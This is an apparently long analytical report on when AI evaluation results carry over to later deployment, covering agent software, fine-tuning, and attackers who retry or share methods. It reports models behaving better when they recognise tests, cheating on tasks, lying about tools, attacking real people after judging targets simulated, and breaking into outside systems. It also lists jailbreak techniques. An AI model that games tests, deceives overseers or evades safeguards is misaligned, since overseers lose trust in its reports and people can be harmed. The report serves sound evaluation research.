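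The double wedge removes this bias but gives less precise estimates. In simulations where users increasingly deferred to the tool, a trial needed at least 175 participants for the double wedge to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision when carry-over was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 participants. For a typical trial, the main reason to choose the double wedge is therefore to learn how the effect changes with use.

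These recommendations apply most directly to tools that give one recommendation per decision and stay the same throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi exclude large language models from the formal scope of their work, though they expect the same ideas to apply. A chatbot's answers depend on how the user writes the prompt, and some systems adjust to a user's preferences as they gather context. Two people with equal access may therefore use systems that behave differently.

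## When tools, prompts or fine-tuning change the system

The forecasts so far assume that the firm uses the same system in September as in January. Suppose instead that in August the firm lets the model search the web. Newcomers' success with the model rises from 60% to 76%, and experienced users' from 70% to 72%. With newcomers in 65% of the seats, the September success rate is 74.6%, but the formula still gives 63.5%. The uplift is 40.6 points instead of 29.5.

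### Two systems under one name

The assumption that fails is consistency, which requires "with the model" to mean one well-defined thing. Here it means two. Call January's version of the system v and September's version v′. The trial measured Y(1, v), but the firm wants Y(1, v′). The average gap between them is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{T+F}(1,v')]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{T+F}(1,v)]=\sum_x \big(m_{v'}(x)-m_v(x)\big)\,f_{T+F}(x)$$

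where $m_v(x)$ is the success rate of group x with version v. In the example the gap is 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 16 = 11.1 points. The January data contain nothing about $m_{v'}$, so no reweighting of those data can recover it.

It is more useful to treat this as a change of version than as a failure of temporal transportability, because that points to a remedy. An evaluator can measure the new system, and can often run the old one beside it if the provider still offers it. Calling it a failure of temporal transportability is also reasonable, since a newcomer "with the model" in September does better than one in January.

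Forastiere and colleagues' results don't cover changes in how an intervention is implemented, which they leave to future research. They note that European governments imposed the same COVID-19 guidelines much less strictly in the autumn of 2020 than in the spring.

Turning on search doesn't affect people without the model, so their forecast success rate of 34% depends on the same assumptions as before. Unless free AI tools have spread in the meantime, the firm could estimate the new system's benefit by measuring the success rate with it in September and subtracting 34 percentage points, without taking the model away from a new control group.

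### A characteristic or a new condition

If the January trial tested several configurations, an evaluator can treat the configuration, C, as one more characteristic and average over it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{T+F}(1)]=\sum_{x,c}\mathbb{E}\big[Y_S^{obs}\mid Z_S=1,\,X_S=x,\,C_S=c\big]\,f_{T+F}(x,c)$$

For this to work, both newcomers and experienced users must have tried the model with and without search, and chance or something else unrelated to their ability must have determined who got search. The evaluator also has to forecast who will have each configuration. Suppose 60% of September's seats have search. If all of those seats belong to newcomers, average success with the model is 73.1%. If the firm gives search to every experienced user before any newcomer, the average is 68.2%.

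If the January trial never included search, the model with search is a new condition, and the firm needs new data on it. Trials with people will often leave out the configuration in question, because the number of possible configurations grows quickly. Four tools that can each be on or off, three system prompts and five fine-tuned copies make 240 combinations.

The improvement a tool brings to one model may not carry over to another, as data on coding agents show. A coding agent combines a model with agent software (also called a scaffold or harness), which gives the model its tools, passes back the results and decides when to stop. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 254 public submissions to SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks on fixing real software bugs. On its 500-problem Verified version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 95 more problems with one agent program,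 epam-ai-run, than with another, sweagent, while Claude 4 Sonnet solved 51 more. An evaluator who applied the older model's gap to the newer one would have been wrong by 44 problems, or almost 9 percentage points. In another pair of programs, the one that did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with GPT-4o.

A formula that adds a score for the model and a score for the agent program still explains 98.9% of the variation in results across 20 of these combinations. But with seven models and ten agent programs, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 results, so the close fit is little evidence that the two effects add. In six of the nine cases that Liu and colleagues tested directly, the effect of the agent program depended on the model. They conclude that no fixed correction for the agent program can recover a ranking of the models.

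### One model under different agent software

In the same data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was run with nine agent programs and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems. Among models that appear with at least two programs, the median gap between best and worst was 15.6 points. The programs may not have caused all of these differences, because different teams made the submissions and some will have worked harder than others.

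The name of the software isn't enough to identify it either. Three submissions that combined epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

Other comparisons hold more of the setup fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, with standard software and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own software. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks for a shop. The researchers changed only the software's strategy for directing the model, and GPT-4o's score moved by up to 26.7 points. The test had 15 tasks, so that is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of two.

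Sometimes changing the agent program hardly changes a model's score. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with a minimal agent program and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one, though Anthropic reported 80.9%.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap between best and worst setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 29.8 points | Liu and colleagues |
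| GPT-4o | τ-bench, retail tasks | 26.7 points | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
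| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.8 points (4.1 with Anthropic's figure) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |

The two gaps for Claude Opus 4.5 are very different, so a model whose score depends little on its software on one benchmark may still be sensitive to it on another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank under different agent programs. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results, but only 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. The paper advises testing under several programs when the question is about the model itself. An evaluation of a product needs to test the model and its software together.

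Changing the agent program can change a system's running cost even when its score stays the same. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) under three agent programs on 642 tasks, and reported that the choice of program affected cost rather than score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one program and 2.6 million with another. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore solve twice as many tasks with the first program, which matters if the old evaluation was meant to show what an attacker could afford.

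Changing the software a model runs in can also change how it reaches its answers. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 read 3% of its answers from an image of a figure when it ran in Claude Code and 31% when it ran in the benchmark's own software. An evaluator who had checked only one of these methods of answering for errors would know little about errors in the other.

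Many release decisions depend on findings that a model could not complete a dangerous task. Better tools can overturn such a finding, because it holds only for the software that the evaluator tried. A finding that the model did complete the task still holds after tools improve, as long as people can still get the setup used in the test.

### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and it can make the model less safe even when nothing in the training data is harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a study from Canada's National Research Council, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on either Dolly or Alpaca, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They used 14,624 examples from each collection, with no questions related to safety. They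 then gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Both models fulfilled substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning on either collection.

The study covered 150 saved versions of the models, partly because the researchers repeated each fine-tuning run five times to see how much the result depended on details that most people would ignore. They changed only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied when the researchers retested the same fine-tuned model, since the model chooses its words partly at random. One test of one fine-tuned copy is therefore a poor guide even to another copy made from the same data in the same way.

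Two papers from 2026 report averages over more models. Both use the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of five models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, using 9,000 examples per run. The average attack success rate on three safety benchmarks (BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal) rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

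The change varied widely around that average of 7.7 points. Training on news topics raised the rate by 19 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it by 3 for GLM-4-9B. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the change ranged from that 3-point fall to a 25-point rise. Knowing a model's fine-tuning data is therefore not enough to correct an old safety result, just as knowing the agent software was not enough to correct a capability score.

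Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, tested ten existing models fine-tuned for particular uses, including medicine, finance and programming. Each was derived from a different model of roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters. On 1,000 prompts written to get round a model's refusals, the average attack success rate was 44.5% for the original models and 53.8% for the fine-tuned ones.

Both papers introduce a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, which gave the researchers some reason to pick cases where safety had fallen. All the models are small by the standards of 2026. The average is in the same direction as in the Canadian study, but its size could be quite different for the largest commercial models.

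### Averaging over many fine-tuned variants

The developer of an open-weight model can't test every copy that other people will make. It could instead estimate the average failure rate across the copies in use,

$$\bar{Y}=\sum_{v} w_v\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1,v)]$$

where $w_v$ is variant v's share of use. This requires a list of the variants, a figure for how much people use each one, a random sample from the list, and a test of every variant in the sample. To carry the average forward, the developer must also assume that future variants will resemble present ones. Nobody has a complete list, because many companies fine-tune models privately.

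The average change in attack success rate across the ten variants in *NeST* depends heavily on how much each variant is used. Compared with the original models, a Russian-language variant of Llama-3.2-1B had a rate 8.4 points lower, while a Chinese-language variant of Phi-4-mini had a rate 32.3 points higher. With all ten variants weighted equally, the rate rises by 9.3 points on average. If the Russian variant accounted for 70% of use and the other nine shared the rest equally, the average rate would fall by 2.5 points. If the Chinese variant had that 70% instead, the average rate would rise by 24.6 points.

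If the ten variants were a random sample and equal weights were right, the true average rise would plausibly lie between about 2 and 17 points. For the next variant, however, the plausible range would run from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 35. Testing more variants would narrow the range for the average but barely change the range for a single variant, because variants differ from one another. An average over variants might help a regulator estimate the total harm from a family of models, but it is of little use to a hospital assessing the one copy it has just fine-tuned.

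Researchers do not choose their samples at random. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, began with about 2,700 models derived from four popular originals on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They kept those with good documentation, picked a varied handful for each original, and then concentrated on two of the four. They say their sample leans towards well-documented models, and it includes some that people had deliberately made less safe.

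Their results, from 15 benchmarks and 12,538 prompts, again vary widely. Among seven fine-tuned variants of Llama-3.2-1B, scores for refusing harmful requests fell by 3 points on average, but one variant lost 14 points and another gained 6. General knowledge and reasoning scores for the seven also fell by about 9 points on average, so fine-tuning can also make old capability results outdated. A smaller group of Qwen3-1.7B variants showed no average loss of safety.

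A developer can also try to make the variants more alike. After Behrouzi and colleagues gave their ten variants the same brief safety training, the attack success rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%. If everyone who fine-tuned a model finished with such a step, test results from a few variants would be a much better guide to the rest. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and real attackers will use other prompts too.

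### New documentation for fine-tuned models

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually learns about it from its model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 of the cards included safety-specific content. The safety sections often gave only a broad warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining what had been tested.

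The paper proposes a standard "safety card" whose results would apply "only to this specific release". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations. They could refer to the original model's card but not copy it. After any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, they should at least recheck the most important safety scenarios and mark which parts of the old card still hold. The card would also record the model's version, its access to tools such as web browsing or code execution, and the date and method of each safety test, so that a later reader could see whether an old result came from the system they are assessing.

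This would put the duty on the right people, since whoever fine-tunes a model is the only one certain to know that it has changed. But the template makes numerical benchmark results optional, so someone could fill in a new card without giving any figure to compare with the old one. Chae and colleagues also discuss the objections that compulsory disclosure is costly and often fails to inform people, and that developers will report what flatters them. They reply that the cards' readers are technically capable, unlike the consumers for whom disclosure has often failed, and they suggest outside audits. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such cards would reduce misuse.

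The proposal covers only models with downloadable weights. Customers who use a model through a company's servers depend on the company to tell them about changes. Developers and regulators set the rules for when a change should trigger a new evaluation.

### The case for reusing a result after a small change

Some changes have very little effect, and if most did, retesting everything after every change would be wasteful. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, it became only slightly less safe. They infer that most of the loss of safety in fine-tuning comes from new content in the training data, and little from the process itself. Fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were on average safer than the original, apparently because OpenAI adds its own safeguards, but they sometimes produced kinds of abusive text that the original had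 not.

Reusing an old result can also be more accurate than running a small new test. Suppose an old system failed on 5% of 2,000 prompts, and after a small change the evaluator can run only 100 new ones. A failure rate estimated from 100 prompts is typically off by about 2.2 percentage points, while the old figure is typically off by only 0.5 points as an estimate for the old system. The old result will on average be closer to the new system's true failure rate than the new test will, unless the change moved that rate by more than about 2.1 points.

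The evaluator doesn't know how far the failure rate has moved, but can estimate the change with a small side-by-side test if the old version is still available. Suppose the evaluator runs both versions on 400 fresh prompts. The new version fails on six that the old one handled and handles two that the old one failed, so the failure rate has risen by an estimated 1 percentage point. Adding that to the 5% from the old test gives 6%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Using only the new version's results on the 400 prompts would have given a margin of about 2.3 points.

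An old result is still useful after a change if the evaluator measures what the change did. The evaluator can't infer that effect from the size of the edit. Changing the random seed, which is about the smallest change possible, moved one model's score by 9 points. The 25-point rise in *SafeGene* came from training a model to tell positive sentences from negative ones.

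## Changes that measured user characteristics do not capture

Reweighting an old result can't correct for changes that the recorded user characteristics don't capture. A model may behave better when it detects a test, attackers may learn or share new methods, and the computer systems they attack may change. In each case, the evaluator has to work out which assumption has failed and what kind of data, if any, would correct the problem.

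### Models that recognize tests

So far the label A has stood for a date. Suppose it now takes the values "test" and "deployment", and Y is a safety failure. Carrying a failure rate from the test to deployment then requires

$$Y(1)\perp A\mid X$$

so that users with the same characteristics see failures equally often in both settings. If the model can tell the settings apart and behaves better in tests, the label affects the outcome directly. The condition then fails even if the test used a perfect sample of later users and took place on the day of release.

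Recognizing a test breaks the condition only if the model also acts on that recognition. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) calls recognition "evaluation awareness" and consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance". If a model recognizes every test and behaves the same anyway, its test results still carry over.

Anthropic partly measured the second step in its November 2026 system card (a safety report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In an automated audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for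 Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. An evaluator therefore can't use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

An experiment can measure the effect by changing only what the prompt tells the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34% could also underestimate cheating in real use, because the model may have suspected a test in some runs without the line.

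On peralice's wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Someone who judged the models by the traps alone could easily overestimate how much more honest the newer model, Fable 5.2, is.

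A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. What a model writes about its situation is therefore an unreliable guide to why it acts. Evaluators also can't assume that tests always make a model look safer than it is.

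Evaluators can also mislabel the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

### Data that could correct for recognition

If an evaluator could record whether the model treated each conversation as a test, they could add that to the characteristics they use to reweight the results. The figures below are invented.

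| | Model takes it for a test | Model takes it for real use |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 6% |
| Share of test conversations | 80% | 20% |
| Share of deployment conversations | 10% | 90% |

The test gives a failure rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. Reweighting to the deployment shares gives 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5%. This works if the model takes some test conversations for real and fails equally often in such conversations in both settings. If the model recognized every test, the evaluator would have no data on how often it fails in conversations it takes for real. The deployment failure rate could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 90.1%, and more tests of the same kind would not narrow the range. The evaluator would need conversations that the model takes for real, either from a convincing simulation of deployment or from actual use.

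Recording what the model believes may also be getting harder. One common safeguard is to have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, but UK AISI's pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties this depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. If a model's reasoning no longer reveals whether it suspects it is being tested, evaluators will have to rely on the model's internal activity or on experiments that vary the prompt.

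According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit good test results, but they imply different behaviour after release.

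### What a clean red-team result proves

In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no failures. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But without an assumption that links the test prompts to deployment, this result sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

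Suppose a model fails on every request in one language and on no others, and that language makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 90% of real use. A test with 520 prompts would miss the problem about 95% of the time, although the model would fail in 90% of real conversations. Temporal transportability is one assumption that would connect the test results to real use, and it holds here if language is among the recorded characteristics. The practical difficulty is then positivity, because the test contains almost no prompts in that language.

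Kaur also compared two red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This would be expected if benchmark designers set out to imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary use. No large public collection of attack traffic seems to exist, so it is unknown whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

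Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a model's true failure rate on the tested kind of prompt is 1%, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts if the failure rate is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. More data of the same kind do help with this part of the problem.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a red team's campaign provokes harmful behaviour from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that finds no harmful behaviour divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, since (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If an unsafe model often recognizes the campaign and therefore misbehaves only 10% of the time, the same result leaves the odds unchanged.

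Laboratories can estimate the 90% by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Even a reported figure would be too optimistic if the new model were better than the reference model at recognizing tests.

Repeating the tests may not help much. Suppose an acceptable model always passes, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of recognizing the whole series of tests and behaving well throughout. Passing then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by at most half, however many tests there are.

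### Users who select themselves or adapt

People choose a model partly for what it can do, so its release can attract users unlike anyone in the test. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users wants help with a cyberattack, and the model gives harmful help to 20% of them and to nobody else, or 0.02% of all users. If word spreads and such users become 1 in 100, the figure rises to 0.2%, even though the model responds to each kind of user as before.

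An influx of attackers would be an ordinary change in the user mix if the developer could see people's intentions, but attackers don't identify themselves. If the developer records only country, account age and subscription type, harmful outcomes become more common among people with the same recorded characteristics, and Assumption 2 fails. A forecast of the user mix would probably also miss the influx, because records from a less capable model would show no similar influx.

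Attackers' use of AI can grow within months. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a 24 November warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Three officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for red teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The warning is based on incidents that organisations reported, so it doesn't show how many attackers there are, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

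The officials also stressed that the attacks exploited known weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes them as saying the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. An earlier finding that AI adds little to what one attacker can do could therefore have remained correct while attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. Anyone using that finding to predict total harm would also have needed to forecast how many attackers there would be and how often each would try.

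Persistence alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. According to CyberScoop, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers using older open models can start a new session and try again. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, independently of the others. An attacker who tries five times has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 20 times has a 64% chance. A test that measured the 5% rate would still be accurate for a single attempt.

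Recording the number of attempts per attacker would fix that forecast, but the data are hard to get. When people use a model through a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account, and it gets no usage data when people run an open model on their own computers.

Attackers also learn which requests get through, so success per attempt rises even when the kind of attacker and the system stay the same. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, where a model refuses particular wordings, from structural safety, where it avoids the harm however people phrase the request. Published attacks have got past refusals with the past tense, another language, encoded text or role play. Evaluators can partly gauge this risk by comparing success rates for familiar attacks with those for attack families they kept out of development. Fresh red teaming can then update the result, but only for methods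 that somebody has already thought of.

### Users who share methods

When people share prompts or finished work, one person's access to the AI can change another's result, which violates the no-interference assumption.

| Colleagues with access | With the model | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Half | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| All | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

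A trial that gives the model to half the staff finds a 35-point difference in success rate between staff with the model and staff without it. Yet giving it to everyone, when nobody had it before, raises success by 50 points, from 20% to 70%. The trial understates the gain because staff without the model benefited from colleagues who had it.

If the proportion of people with access changes after the trial, Y(z) has a different distribution at the later date, and Assumption 2 fails unless X includes that proportion. A larger trial at the same firm would not help, because it would still test only one proportion. An evaluator could instead vary the proportion randomly across teams and estimate how results depend on it. This works if people share with their teammates but rarely with other teams.

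Forastiere and colleagues warn that the same problem could arise in their COVID-19 example, because travel between states had increased by the autumn of 2020. They leave the problem to future research.

When attackers share methods, a rare success can become a common one. Suppose 200 attackers work separately, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a way past a model's safeguards. On average, one succeeds. If anyone who finds a method shares it with the rest, there is a 63% chance that all 200 will have one. A red team whose members work separately could measure the 0.5% accurately but would poorly predict how many attackers end up with a working method.

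Attackers use common tools. Martin reports that the NCSC identified Artex as the framework receiving the most attention. Other analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build custom software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify the group behind each one. Researchers may therefore struggle to tell who is sharing methods with whom.

### Changes in the world

Changes outside the model and its users can also make a result outdated. Forastiere and colleagues discuss whether the effect of in-person primaries in spring 2020 on COVID-19 deaths could have predicted the effect of the general election on 3 November. A forecaster would have had to account for in-person turnout, the weather, the number of infections, mask-wearing and distancing, hospital readiness, and mutations of the virus.

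Some of these are easier to handle than others. A forecaster can predict the weather from past trends, but the number of infections depends on earlier restrictions and events, so the forecast has to include those too. Behaviour and mutations are hard to measure, so X will usually omit them. Shortages of medical supplies and protective equipment also raised the death rate in the spring. If supplies had improved by November, a forecast that ignored the improvement could have been too high.

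An unmeasured factor can violate both assumptions behind the forecast. A deadlier variant would change the number of deaths among people with the same recorded characteristics, violating Assumption 2. A more infectious variant would change how the number of infections grows, violating Assumption 3.

In a cybersecurity evaluation, whether an attacker succeeds depends partly on how many of the target's weaknesses remain unpatched, which can change quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the head of the NCSC noted in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. An evaluator can record how up to date each target is, but not which vulnerabilities are still undiscovered.

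Measuring a condition helps only if the old data include cases like the future one. In the COVID-19 example, the forecaster can match a future date in one state with a past date in another where conditions were similar. A cybersecurity evaluator could likewise test a model against organisations with different levels of patching. But when a free AI tool becomes available everywhere at once, the old data don't show what people do once they have it.

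### Short gaps and recent data

Temporal transportability is more plausible over a short gap, because less has time to change. Forastiere and colleagues compare a summer forecast of the November election's effect with one made in early October. By October, a forecaster could have predicted turnout and hospitals' readiness better, and already knew a good deal about how people's behaviour had changed since spring. But the course of the epidemic was still hard to predict, because temperatures were falling, people were gathering indoors more often and the effect of reopening schools was uncertain.

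Recent data can also update a forecast without a new trial, as when the firm counted its newcomers in September. Infections recorded over the summer could also have updated the election forecast. This works well for gradual changes in what the records measure.

A short gap between testing and use doesn't help with test recognition, since a model can behave differently in the two settings on the same day. It also helps little when a change is sudden, because a failure rate measured one day can be wrong the next if someone publishes a new way around the model's safeguards.

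Recent data can also lag behind events. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC officials dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may refer to different measures, but an evaluator who relied on the first could have assumed that little had changed, two months after AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

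Releasing a model can suddenly change who uses it. Even a test that ends the day before release can't include people who start using the model because of what they hear about it afterwards. If their intentions and methods differ from those of the test's participants, the developer needs post-release data to find out how often the model fails with them.

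## How well earlier measurements have predicted later ones

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made before release with what happened afterward for three releases of the models behind ChatGPT. To make the forecasts, they used a method called deployment simulation. They took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had the candidate model write the next reply, and counted how often that reply went wrong. After the release, they counted failures in real conversations with the new model in the same way.

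### Deployment simulation as a one-date forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The candidate model replies, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the reply using fixed instructions for each kind of failure. The forecast is the share of replies that fail.

Williams and colleagues do not connect their method with the work of Forastiere and colleagues, but it fits the formula for one future date (Proposition 1) if each conversation opening h counts as a characteristic. Let m(h) be the chance that the released model's reply to opening h fails, and $\tilde m(h)$ the same chance in the simulation. Then

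$$\underbrace{\sum_h m(h)\,f_{T+F}(h)}_{\text{failure rate after release}}\quad\text{is forecast by}\quad\underbrace{\sum_h \tilde m(h)\,f_S(h)}_{\text{failure rate in simulation}}$$

where $f_S$ is the mix of openings in the old conversations and $f_{T+F}$ is the mix after release. The firm in the seats example kept January's success rates and updated its user mix. Deployment simulation does the reverse, testing the new model afresh on the old mix.

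The forecast therefore relies on the mix of openings staying the same and on the consistency condition, which requires the simulated system to behave like the released one. Ignorability isn't a problem, because the researchers run the candidate on every opening and no user chooses which model answers. Temporal transportability is also more plausible than in a trial with people, because a model whose weights, instructions and tools stay the same should respond to the same text in much the same way in March as in January.

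The openings contain the older model's replies. Some conversations would have gone differently with a new model, so its release can itself change the mix of openings.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure, including disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misaligned actions, such as lying about tools. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, so the forecast reached roughly six to fifteen weeks ahead.

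OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. According to the full paper, Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered the final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

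### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing tests predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. The existing tests cover only disallowed content and use difficult prompts from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%).

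Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation still did better, with 9 of 10 correct compared with 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the two methods did about equally well, with 8 and 9 correct. When Williams and colleagues included misaligned actions, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

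### Predicting the rate itself

Williams and colleagues measure errors in forecast rates as ratios. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The median error across the three releases was also a factor of 1.5. The table shows two of the best forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two of the worst.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
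|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

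A forecast also has to beat the simplest assumption, that each rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this "no change" forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across categories was slightly worse. The planned statistical test gave p = 0.6567, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

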